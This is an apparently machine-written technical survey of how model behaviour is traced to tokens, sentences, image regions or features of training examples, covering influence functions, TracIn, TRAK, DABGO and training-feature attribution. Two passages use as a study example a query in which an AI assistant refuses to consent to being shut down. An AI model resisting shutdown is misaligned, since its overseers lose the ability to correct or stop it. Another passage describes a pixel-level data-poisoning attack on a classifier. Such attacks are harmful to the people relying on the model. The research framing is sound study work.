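# Tracing model behaviour to parts of training examples: tokens, sentences, image regions and features

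## Why a score for a whole training example is often too coarse

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model. Developers use it to trace errors, find mislabelled or poisoned data and decide what belongs in a training set. It usually produces one number per example. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that assigns a score to every item in the training set. An item is a picture for an image classifier and typically a document for a language model. Finer-grained attribution aims to identify which words of the document, or which region of the picture, produced the behaviour.

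Suppose a language model trains on millions of web pages, including a long one about restoring old motorcycles that is harmless except for one abusive sentence in the comments. The model later repeats the abuse, and an attribution method gives the page a high score. The score does not show which sentence to cut, so a developer acting on it can only delete the whole page and lose a lot of good text. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) note in *IF-GUIDE* that training documents typically run to thousands of tokens (the words or fragments of words that a language model reads) and that most of a partly toxic document is often benign.

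The score may also miss the page. Suppose the page has 2,000 tokens, and the 20 abusive ones each have an influence of 1 on the model's output while the rest have none. The average is 0.01. Another page, slightly related throughout, might average 0.02 and rank higher, although no part of it matters much. Losing a strong local signal through averaging is called dilution. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. In their example, a standard score ranked a true source 582nd out of 1,000. Averaging was only part of the problem, because changing how they computed the gradients moved the same document to first place.

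Coalson and colleagues tested how much a developer can reduce a model's toxicity using whole-document scores. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on a billion tokens of web text, scored every training example for its influence on a large set of toxic outputs, deleted the top scorers and retrained from scratch. Deleting up to a tenth of the data cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half cut it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts what comes next, worsened by 21%, and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%. These poor results may be due to noise as well as coarseness. High-influence documents often contained common tokens such as punctuation and "the", which have nothing to do with abuse, so the scores were probably noisy.

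Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models by filtering either whole documents or single tokens from the training text. Token filtering worsened the models' predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did, but did less harm to their predictions of biology papers, which the models were meant to handle well. They also note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English pages. The experiment supports the view that unwanted material sits in small parts of documents, but it doesn't show whether influence scores can find that material, because a classifier chose the tokens.

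### The influence function

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's adjustable parameters, each measuring how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If two texts have gradients that point the same way, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other, and most attribution methods use this fact.

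A developer would like to know how the model would have turned out without a given example, but retraining once for each example is far too slow. Researchers can instead train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this approach, called datamodels. Each observation in the regression still requires a training run. The influence function avoids retraining. It comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

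The derivation is short. Give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and see how the best parameters $\theta$ shift. At the minimum of the average training loss $J$ the gradient is zero, so with the extra weight the parameters must satisfy

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) + \epsilon\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ shows that the parameters move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The last step is to ask what that movement does to some measured quantity $f$, for instance the log-probability of the abusive sentence. That output is the query, the behaviour whose origin is in question. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the query is

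$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient, with a minus sign because training moves against the gradient of the loss. When $f$ is a log-probability, a positive score means more weight on $z$ would make the output more likely. With $N$ training examples, dividing the score by $N$ gives the predicted effect of adding one more copy of $z$, and reversing the sign of the result gives the predicted effect of removing it.

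The inverse Hessian is the least intuitive of the three factors. Koh and Liang interpret it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many other examples, one training page can move them only slightly in that direction. It can move them further in directions that barely change the loss on the other examples.

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which large neural networks do not do. Koh and Liang removed single examples, retrained, and found that the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones, but they did this on a logistic regression model for handwritten digits, where the assumption holds. For modern networks, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, report that several earlier studies had found influence functions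 inaccurate. They replace $H$ with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant to its diagonal, a step known as damping. The resulting score approximates a more modest quantity, which is how the model would shift if one adjusted its loss on $z$ while penalising any departure from its present parameters and outputs. They leave open how well that quantity reflects the original training run, and the same uncertainty applies to any score for part of an example derived from it.

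The other obstacle is computation. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion times a billion entries, so nobody can invert it directly. The standard estimators differ mainly in what they use instead.

- The gradient dot product drops the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly.
- Gradient cosine also divides each gradient by its length. As Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, explain, this stops examples with unusually large gradients from ranking high for every query.
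- EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's share of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, which a computer can handle. Grosse and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters.
- TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, treats the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over several trained models.
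- TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, needs no Hessian. It adds up gradient dot products, weighted by the size of the training step, over copies of the model saved during training.

TracIn also measures something slightly different from the influence function. It estimates how much the query's loss fell at the training steps that used the example, whereas the influence function estimates how the loss would change if the example were removed. Pruthi and colleagues point to duplicated data, where deleting one copy may change nothing even though the model learned a great deal from the copies together.

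None of these estimators has displaced the rest, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) still includes EK-FAC, TRAK and TracIn in its experiments. Success on a small task does not reliably predict success on a large one. When Chang and colleagues used TRAK to find sentences that state a given fact, its mean reciprocal rank (1 if a correct sentence always comes first) was 0.401 with a few hundred candidates per query and 0.001 with 19.6 million. They attribute much of the failure to the lack of length normalisation and to a correction applied once per example instead of once per token.

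### Feature attribution and its blind spot

Feature attribution, a separate line of research, scores the parts of one input, such as words or pixels, by how much they affect a number computed from that input. These scores don't show which parts of the training examples influenced the model. The simplest version is a saliency map, which is a heatmap of the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel.

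Plain gradients can miss features that plainly matter, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan showed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). In their example a tiny network's output rises in step with its single input $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map gives the input no credit, although raising it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between them:

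$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the input's score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all the parts add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

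Feature attribution can mark only what is present in the test input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass and labels a cow in a desert as a camel. The grass in the training pictures helps to explain the mistake, but a heatmap of the desert photograph cannot highlight grass. Attribution to whole training examples may retrieve the right picture of a cow without showing that the background mattered. Hybrid methods try to address both problems by applying feature attribution to an influence score, which highlights parts of the training example.

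### What can count as a part

The smallest unit usually used for text is the token. Grosse and colleagues use heatmaps to colour each token of a training document by its share of the influence, and sometimes nearly all the influence comes from a single phrase or sentence. A span, meaning a run of neighbouring tokens like this, is often a more natural unit because abuse or a statement of fact seldom fits in one token.

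Some patterns can't be located in a single word. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studies models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to predict that it does when the two share many words, so they may predict that "the banker is tall" follows from "The banker is in a tall building". The cause is the overlap between the two sentences, which is an artifact, a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but isn't part of the task the model should learn.

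In images, it makes sense to score regions rather than single pixels because, as Bacha and George observe, a pixel conveys little on its own and gains its meaning from its neighbours. A more abstract option is to score learned features, which are directions or units in the model's internal activity that represent recognisable concepts. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) applies concept-level attribution to diffusion models, a family of image generators.

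### Neighbouring questions

Other kinds of highlighting are easily mistaken for showing which part of a training example mattered. One of them, feature attribution, marks the words of the prompt that the model relied on. If the motorcycle model turns abusive whenever a prompt mentions neighbours, feature attribution may well pick out the word "neighbour". That helps a developer predict when the abuse will recur, but it doesn't help them find the training sentence the model learned it from.

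Text-matching tools mark passages of the output that appear word for word in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built one such tool, *OLMoTrace*, for a family of open language models, and warn users against reading the matching documents as causes of the output. Work by Chang and colleagues supports this warning. They compared BM25, a classical keyword search, with their own gradient-based method. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, but the gradient-based method was better at finding passages that raised the model's probability of stating it, which they measured by training the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. Some of the influential passages did not contain the fact at all and seemed only to reinforce which names or kinds of answer are common.

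Finally, a toxicity classifier labels words by what they mean to a reader, regardless of their effect in training, so it can miss words that shaped the model's behaviour and flag words that had little effect. In an example from Pezeshkpour and colleagues, a model has wrongly learned to treat "yo" and exclamation marks as signs of a toxic message, and it misjudges the friendly "yo! that's sick". The cause could be the "!" in a training example such as "shut up!", which no list of offensive words would include. Conversely, many classifiers would flag a slur that a news report quotes in order to condemn it, though the slur might have done little to make the model abusive.

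## How influence is divided among the tokens of a document

A token score is the share of a training document's influence on a query that a method assigns to one of the document's tokens. The usual way to compute it, from Grosse and colleagues, follows almost directly from the formula for the influence of a whole document. That formula multiplies the document's training gradient by quantities that depend only on the query and the model. The training gradient is a sum with one term for each position in the text, so multiplying each term separately by those quantities gives a number for each position, and these numbers add up to the document's score.

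### A score for each layer and position

For a given query, one can combine the query gradient and the inverse Hessian once and reuse the result for every document:

$$v = -(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{I}_f(z) \approx v^\top\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the damping constant. Because EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, $v$ splits into one piece per layer, and the influence is a sum over layers.

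Splitting influence further by token position depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses its parameters. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, while its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately with the same weights. Grosse's team compute influence only for the MLP weights, which make up most of the parameters, and hold the rest fixed. They acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns of influence.

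Take one weight matrix $W_\ell$. At position $t$ it receives a vector $a_{\ell,t}$, the input activation, and produces the output $h_{\ell,t} = W_\ell\, a_{\ell,t}$. Raising the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ slightly raises the $i$-th output by that amount times the $j$-th input. The effect on the loss is then the loss's sensitivity to the $i$-th output times the $j$-th input. If $\delta_{\ell,t}$ is the vector of those sensitivities (the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_{\ell,t}$), the gradient at position $t$ is the table of all such products, which mathematicians call an outer product. The same matrix acts at every position, so its full gradient is the sum:

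$$\nabla_{W_\ell} L = \sum_t \delta_{\ell,t}\, a_{\ell,t}^\top.$$

Now arrange layer $\ell$'s piece of $v$ into a matrix $V_\ell$ of the same shape as $W_\ell$. The influence becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) \approx \sum_\ell \sum_t \delta_{\ell,t}^\top\, V_\ell\, a_{\ell,t}.$$

Each term in the double sum is the score of one position in one layer. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and $V_\ell$ has 0.2 and −0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At one position the input is (1, 2) and the output gradient is (0.5, −1), which gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.1) × 2 = 0.3. At another position the input is (2, 0) and the output gradient is (−0.5, 1), which gives −0.2. The layer contributes 0.1 in total. Adding the two outer products before multiplying by $V_\ell$ gives the same number.

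An ordinary training step already produces everything this calculation needs. The forward pass, in which the model reads the text, gives the activations at every position, and the backward pass, which works back from the loss to the weights, gives the output gradients. Training software then adds up the outer products, because the optimiser uses only the total. To get token scores, a program multiplies by $V_\ell$ before adding. Scoring every token in a 2,000-token document therefore takes one backward pass rather than 2,000.

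One pass can also serve many queries. The gradient of a short query is a sum of a few outer products, so it is a low-rank matrix that a few pairs of vectors can represent. Its product with the inverse Hessian may not have low rank, but Grosse and colleagues found that keeping only 32 pairs per matrix caused negligible error in the influence estimates. They could therefore hold hundreds of queries in memory and score each training document against all of them.

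The result for one query and one document is a table of layers by tokens. Grosse's team show such a table for a query in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, with a training passage of 512 tokens and the layers grouped into nine blocks. The entries for a token add up to its score, the entries for a block add up to that block's share, and the whole table adds up to the estimated influence of the passage.

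Yu and colleagues apply the same decomposition to other estimators, and reworked TRAK to operate layer by layer to make this possible. They average the training loss over a document's tokens, whereas Grosse's team sum it. Each token's score is therefore divided by the document's length, which dilutes the scores in longer documents.

One can also split the query by token. The log-probability of an output sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a document's influence on the sentence is the sum of its influences on those tokens. These scores show which output tokens a document contributed to, but not which tokens in the document were responsible.

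The label "token-wise" could refer to dividing influence among the tokens of the output or among those of the training text. *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2024) presents RapidIn, a system that compresses gradients more than 200,000-fold, stores them and searches them for the training data behind a given output. The abstract describes an influence estimate for each training example. The documentation of the RapidIn code lists "token-wise influence" as an optional calculation, off by default, and doesn't specify which tokens it means. The title therefore isn't evidence that RapidIn locates influence within a document.

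### What a highlighted token does not mean

A token's score measures the contribution of the weight update at that token's position. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading it as the influence the document would lose without the token, and Yu and colleagues repeat the warning. The two differ because the update at one position depends on the rest of the text. By the middle layers, attention has mixed information from earlier tokens into the activation at each position. The output gradient depends on later tokens, because the model uses what it computed at this position to predict them. A token can therefore get a high score because of words elsewhere in the document.

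Punctuation is a plausible case. If some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) gather information about a sentence into its full stop, the updates at the full stop may account for much of the sentence's influence. Deleting the full stop might still change little, because the words that supplied the information would remain. Grosse's team suggest this possibility but did not measure how often it happens. Some of the punctuation that Coalson and colleagues found in high-influence documents may therefore be where the model stores a summary of real content, though some may be noise.

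Highlights also fall one token too early. The model predicts the next token at each position, so the update that trains it to continue "President" with "George" takes place at "President". Grosse and colleagues show this with the prompt "The first President of the United States was", which the model completes with "George Washington". One influential training passage, about Thanksgiving proclamations, names Washington several times, and its heatmap often highlights the word before "George". Deleting only the highlighted words would remove the title "President" but leave Washington's name in the passage.

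The team could also learn very little from whether a single token's score was positive or negative, although in principle a negative score means that the update at that position made the output less likely. Part of the reason may be that scores of opposite sign can nearly cancel, as they do in the small example above, so neither means much alone. The team uses the heatmaps to find the part of a passage that matters, roughly to the level of a sentence or paragraph.

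For the page about motorcycles with one abusive comment, a developer would do better to add up the scores in each sentence than to rank the words. Adding them up removes the effect of the one-place shift and much of the exchange between neighbouring words, but not the effect of context from other sentences.

A token's score also grows with the size of its gradient. In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) use influence functions to find the training text behind leaked personal information. They report that current influence functions estimate the influence of tokens with large gradients poorly and may overestimate it. The loss function also affects the gradients, and Yu and colleagues find that the choice of loss function strongly affects which tokens stand out.

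### Erasing a token from the targets or from the inputs

A more direct approach defines a token's influence by a counterfactual, which is how the trained model would differ if that token were removed. Grosse and colleagues tried this in addition to the position scores described above. Each token in a training text is both a target, which the model predicts from the preceding text, and an input, which the model uses to predict what follows. Grosse and colleagues erased these two roles separately.

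Erasing a target is simple because the loss has one term for each predicted token. Setting that term to zero removes the target without changing the text. The model still reads the token but is no longer trained to predict it. The target score is the influence of that one term.

Target scores and position scores divide the same total differently. The computation at "President" helps to predict "George" and also, through attention, "Washington". The prediction of "Washington" in turn draws on the computation at both earlier words. With invented numbers, the influence of the phrase "President George Washington" might break down like this:

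| | Loss on "George" | Loss on "Washington" | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights acting at "President" | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Weights acting at "George" | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Target score** | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The position score is the sum of a row, so "President" gets 6. The target score is the sum of a column, so "George" gets 5 and the one-place shift disappears. Both sets of scores total 9.

Target scores are cheap to compute. The influence of one loss term is a dot product between that term's gradient and a fixed direction in parameter space, and such a dot product is simply the rate at which the token's log-probability changes when the parameters move in that direction. Grosse's team therefore move the parameters a small step $\alpha$ towards making the query more likely, $\theta' = \theta + \alpha H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f$, and compare:

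$$\text{target score of } x_t \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta'}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\alpha}.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before the token $x_t$. A token that becomes more likely after the step gets a positive score. Scoring all the tokens in the document takes one forward pass with each set of parameters and no backward pass.

Erasing an input token is harder to define because the token has no term of its own in the loss. It enters the network as an embedding, a vector that represents the token, and can affect every later prediction. Grosse and colleagues formulate erasure as setting this vector to zero, but say they could not find a satisfying formulation.

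They don't discuss the reasons at length, though some are easy to see. A zero vector is not the same as a missing token, because later positions can still attend to its position. The model may also not have been trained on such inputs, so its output could reflect the unusual input more than the missing word. Deleting the token would shift everything after it and join words that were apart. Replacing it with another word would measure the difference between the two words. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem because it needs a neutral baseline, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black image.

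The team approximates the effect of zeroing a token's embedding. They multiply the embedding by $1+\epsilon$ and compute how the document's influence changes as $\epsilon$ moves slightly away from zero. Because a network is not linear, this slope may not predict what would happen if the embedding were set to zero.

The calculation again compares the model before and after the small step towards the query. For each model, one backward pass shows how strongly the probability of the whole training text responds to rescaling each token's embedding. A token's input score is the change in this response divided by $\alpha$. The score is high if the step towards the query makes the model's predictions of the training text depend more on that token. Unlike position scores and target scores, input scores do not generally add up to the document's influence.

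Grosse and colleagues compared the three kinds of score on their 52-billion-parameter model. One query was "Water is composed of", which the model completes with "hydrogen and oxygen". The most influential passage they found is about hydrogen-powered cars and contains almost the same sentence. The input score highlights "water" and the target score highlights "hydrogen". The position score highlights "of", as expected from the one-place shift, because the model predicts "hydrogen" from that position.

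The other comparison uses the query about an assistant that refuses to be shut down, together with a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. The position score highlights words such as "he" and "well", while the target score highlights "monster" and "anything to drink", which fit the shared theme of survival much better. These examples favour the target score for finding exact words, but there are only two, and people judged them by eye. A word can seem relevant to a reader without having had much effect in training.

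### Influence through shared words

Another definition uses the embeddings, which Grosse and colleagues leave out of their calculation. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) applied TracIn to only the embedding layer of classifiers built on BERT, an earlier kind of language model. The gradient for a word's embedding is zero in any text that doesn't contain the word, so only words that occur in both the training sentence and the test sentence contribute to the product of their gradients. The influence is therefore a sum with one term per shared word.

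In one of their examples, a training comment complains that someone is "too lazy to fix tags" and later adds "end it". The researchers measured its influence on two toxic test comments that each contain "lazy" and "end". The first calls a person too lazy to remember anything, and "lazy" accounts for 7.6 of the total influence of 9.2 (ignoring signs). The second mentions "the lazy days of summer" and urges the reader to end their life, and "end" accounts for 3.1 of 3.5. A token's score therefore depends on the query as well as the document, so no single word on the motorcycle page is the most influential for every behaviour of the model.

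Context also matters, although the method compares only shared words. Yeh and colleagues compared the gradients for "not" in pairs of sentences. The similarity was 0.34 when both sentences used "not" to deny liking something, and −0.05 when one used it in "not only". The gradients pass back through all the layers above the embeddings, so they reflect how the model used the word.

This definition gives no score to a training word that is missing from the query, however much the word mattered. Some of its effect may appear in the scores of the start and end markers, which all inputs share. That helps to find related sentences with no words in common, but it doesn't show which words related them. The retraining evidence supports the method's ranking of whole examples but doesn't test how it divides influence among their words. On two of the three tasks, deleting the 10 examples that the embedding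 method ranked highest changed the prediction on a test text more than deleting the top 100 from TracIn's usual last-layer version.

### Editing the text

A developer usually wants to know how the model would have differed if a passage had been missing or had read differently. Only retraining answers this fully. A substitute that takes less compute is to edit the document and calculate the influence of the new version, with the same query and model. The part of the calculation that takes the most compute, $v$, doesn't change, so each version needs only one more training gradient.

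Unlike erasing a word only as a target or only as an input, deleting it in this way removes both roles and changes the context of everything that follows. Suppose a page states a fact twice. The model can predict the second statement by copying from the first, so the second has a small gradient and a low score. Deleting the first statement makes the second harder to predict and increases its gradient, which makes up for part of the influence the page has lost. Scores computed on the original page would not include this change.

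Grosse and colleagues recommend such edits for finding out which aspect of a passage was influential. They used them to study word order and found that influence falls to nearly zero when the key phrases of a passage appear in the opposite order. Both versions contain the same words, so the drop comes from their order, which a heatmap of single tokens cannot show. Editing can test for such an effect, but someone has to think of the edit first, and the result is still an estimate of influence rather than a measurement from retraining.

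### Updating the model on the query

The influence function was introduced as the effect of a training text on the query. The formula for target scores reverses this usual direction by moving the model towards the query and measuring the effect on the training text. For small changes the two are equal, because the Hessian is symmetric and it makes no difference which of the two gradients one multiplies first.

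*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete method, DABGO, on this reversal. DABGO starts from an output $\hat{x}$ that the model has generated and makes two altered copies of the model. It trains one copy for ten steps to lower the loss on $\hat{x}$, making the output more likely, and the other for ten steps to raise the loss, making the output less likely. Each step divides the gradient by an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions on the training data are to each parameter, so that parameters important for other texts move less. This division serves the same purpose as the inverse Hessian but uses a simpler approximation that ignores interactions between parameters.

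They then run the training data through both copies. The score of a training example is the absolute difference between its two losses. For a single token $x_t$ the formula is

$$\sigma(x_t;\hat{x}) = \big|\log p_{\theta_-}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big|,$$

where $\theta_-$ are the parameters after the steps towards the output and $\theta_+$ those after the steps away from it. No training example needs a gradient for its score, but the method does require two passes over the whole training set for each query.

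This is close to the target score of Grosse and colleagues, but two differences affect how to read the highlights. First, ten steps in each direction can take the model further than one very small step, so the result is not strictly a derivative. Second, the absolute value removes the sign, so a training token that becomes less likely as the output becomes more likely gets the same score as one that becomes more likely by the same amount. This also means that token scores don't add up to the example's score, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the example's loss but not in the sum of absolute values.

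Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two small models with the GPT-2 architecture, trained from scratch on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and 2 million tokens of literary texts, respectively. To evaluate a retrieval method, they trained the model for one step on the examples it retrieved and measured how much the probability of an output changed, in either direction. On Wikipedia, with the top three examples, the probability changed by 101% of its original value when they used both altered copies, 83% when they used only the steps away from the output, and 23% when they used only the steps towards it. BM25, the keyword search, did better than DABGO when they retrieved a single example (159% against 134%) and worse when they retrieved three or more.

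They also retrained the literary model without the 20, 50 or 100 examples that each method ranked highest for four generated texts, which was at most 0.6% of the training set. Removing the examples DABGO ranked highest raised the loss on the generated texts more than removing those picked by BM25 or two other methods. This is good evidence for DABGO's ranking of examples, though it comes from very few outputs. The examples are blocks of 256 tokens that overlap by half, so text from a deleted block could remain in its neighbours.

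The evidence for the token scores consists of examples. When the Wikipedia model received the prompt "Ancient Rome.", it wrote a sentence containing "centered on the city of Rome". The abstract that DABGO ranked first contained this exact phrase, and the phrase had the highest token scores. This is a sensible result, but a search for matching words would have marked the same phrase, so the example can't show that the scores detect anything beyond shared wording.

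The literary example has less overlap. Its prompt came from Edward P. Roe's novel *His Sombre Rivals*, and the model continued with a confused first-person account of a battle. The top-ranked passage is a battle scene from the same novel, and its highlighted tokens include "flag", "fires", "bullets" and several instances of "I". Berdoz and colleagues take this to suggest that the method picks up the narrative voice as well as the subject. However, "I" is common in any first-person story, and the highlight has no plus or minus sign, so it doesn't show whether the steps towards the output made the word more or less likely. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the highlighted tokens play a causal role. Their retraining runs removed whole blocks, which doesn't show whether removing only "flag" and "bullets" would have made any difference.

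## How feature attribution is applied to an influence score

Target scores and the log-probability differences that Berdoz and colleagues use both rely on a language model making a prediction at every token. An image classifier makes one prediction per picture and a sentiment classifier one per review, so their training loss has no separate term for each pixel or word. To find out which part of a training example mattered to such a model, researchers compute an influence score between the example and a query, then apply feature attribution to that score.

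To explain a misclassified photograph, a developer can first rank the training pictures by their influence on it. For each picture near the top or bottom of the ranking, they then hold the model and the photograph fixed and calculate how the influence score would change with each pixel of the training picture. The result is a heatmap of the training picture. A different photograph would give a different heatmap of the same training picture. The input scores of Grosse and colleagues work the same way, measuring how a document's influence changes when a token's embedding is rescaled.

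### From poisoning attacks to explanations

Koh and Liang derived the necessary formula in 2017. Besides the effect of removing a training example, they wanted to predict the effect of altering it. Swapping an example for an edited version amounts to removing one and adding the other, so the predicted effect depends on the difference between the influences of the two versions. For a very small edit, this difference becomes a derivative with respect to the training input $x$:

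$$\nabla_x\, \mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The last factor describes how each input value affects each entry of the training gradient. The full table would be enormous, but automatic differentiation software can multiply by it without building it.

Koh and Liang used the derivative to attack a network that distinguished dogs from fish. For each of 591 test pictures that the network classified correctly, they repeatedly nudged the pixels of a training picture in the direction that would do the most harm according to the formula, and retrained only the top layer after each step. Altering one of the 1,800 training pictures flipped the prediction on 57% of the test pictures, and altering ten flipped all but one. The edits were so small that they left the picture unchanged when its pixel values were stored in the usual 8-bit format.

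These attacks are good evidence that the derivative predicts the effect of small edits, at least when only the top layer is trained. They are weaker evidence that it identifies the content the model learned from, because a pixel has a large derivative whenever a tiny edit there would have a large effect, even if the model learned nothing from that part of the image.

Koh and Liang note that the derivative can help to identify the responsible features, and they used it that way once, so Bacha and George are a little unfair to write that they did not recognise its potential for explanation. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients, described by 127 features, to predict who would return to hospital. They had removed all but four of the children from the training data, and three of those four did return. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.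 For one of these errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients, and the derivative showed that the feature marking a patient as a child contributed much of this influence. The model's coefficients alone would not have revealed the problem, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than this one.

### Variants for text and images

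Pezeshkpour and colleagues named the approach training-feature attribution in 2021 and developed it into a family of methods for finding artifacts in text datasets. Each method combines a way of scoring the training examples with a way of using those scores to pick out words.

The scores were either relative influence or similarity. Relative influence divides an example's influence by the size of the parameter change it causes, which keeps out examples that affect every prediction. Similarity measures how close the model's internal representations of two texts are. It takes much less computation but does not directly measure the effect of training, since the same model would give a text the same similarity score whether or not it had trained on that text. A heatmap built on similarity therefore shows why the model represents two texts similarly, which may or may not be why the training text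 was influential.

Methods attribute an influence score to individual words either by taking the gradient of the score with respect to each word's embedding or by applying Integrated Gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the training text. The gradient for each embedding is a vector, so the method must reduce it to one number per word.

A developer can inspect the resulting heatmaps one at a time, which is the only way to spot patterns such as overlap between two sentences. To find single-word artifacts, Pezeshkpour and colleagues also pool the results. For each query, they take the most and least influential training examples (10% from each end in one experiment), extract the highest-scoring word from each example, and count how often each word appears. If a toxicity classifier has wrongly learned to react to exclamation marks, "!" should appear near the top of the list even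 if no single heatmap shows the problem convincingly.

Their other way of pooling needs no gradient with respect to the words. They train a small logistic regression to tell high-influence examples from low-influence ones, using only which words each example contains. Words with large weights are correlated with influence, so a harmless word that often accompanies the responsible one could also get a large weight. The classifier also ignores word order. Despite these limitations, this simple variant performed best on some datasets in their case studies.

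Bacha and George brought training-feature attribution to image models in 2025. They chose gradient cosine as the score because it is cheaper than an influence function and because influence functions gave them disappointing results, often ranking odd or mislabelled pictures at the top. The two are closer than they look. With very heavy damping, the inverse Hessian becomes almost the same in every direction, and relative influence then ranks training examples in the same order as gradient cosine. Their heatmap for a training image $x$ and a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ is

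$$\nabla_x \cos\!\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\, \nabla_\theta L(z)\big).$$

Such maps are usually speckled, so the researchers apply SmoothGrad. This method adds random noise to the training picture, computes a map for each of about 50 noisy copies and averages the maps. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether the speckle reflects something real in the model or a defect of the method. If the speckle is real, smoothing discards part of the explanation.

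*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) traces influence to pixels without differentiating an influence score. It replaces the classifier's last layer with a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose output is a sum of contributions, one from each training picture. Each contribution is a coefficient times the inner product of the training and test pictures' internal features, so it splits exactly into one term per feature. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, a standard technique, then passes these terms back through the network to the pixels, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it.

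The result is a pair of heatmaps, one on the training picture and one on the test picture. In one example, a slanted 9 that the model misclassified as a 3 matches the three horizontal strokes of several training 3s. Explaining one prediction on handwritten digits took under a thousandth of a second, compared with about 13 minutes for influence functions. In exchange for this speed, the method takes the network's earlier layers as given, so it can show how the last layer uses the features but not how a training picture shaped them.

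### A worked example with two features

Bacha and George motivate their method with a model small enough to solve exactly. The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and every training point has $x_2 = 0$ except $(0, 2)$, which has label 2. Only that point therefore carries information about the second feature.

The model is ridge regression, a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights, scaled by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, its weight on the second feature is $2 \times 2/(2^2 + 1) = 0.8$. At the test point $(0, 3)$, it predicts $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$.

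Because the model is linear, we can write the prediction as a sum with one term for each feature of each training point. The only nonzero term is for the second feature of $(0, 2)$. It equals the label times the feature value times $3/5$, or $2 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 2.4$. Attribution to whole examples would identify the right point, and this finer split also identifies the right feature.

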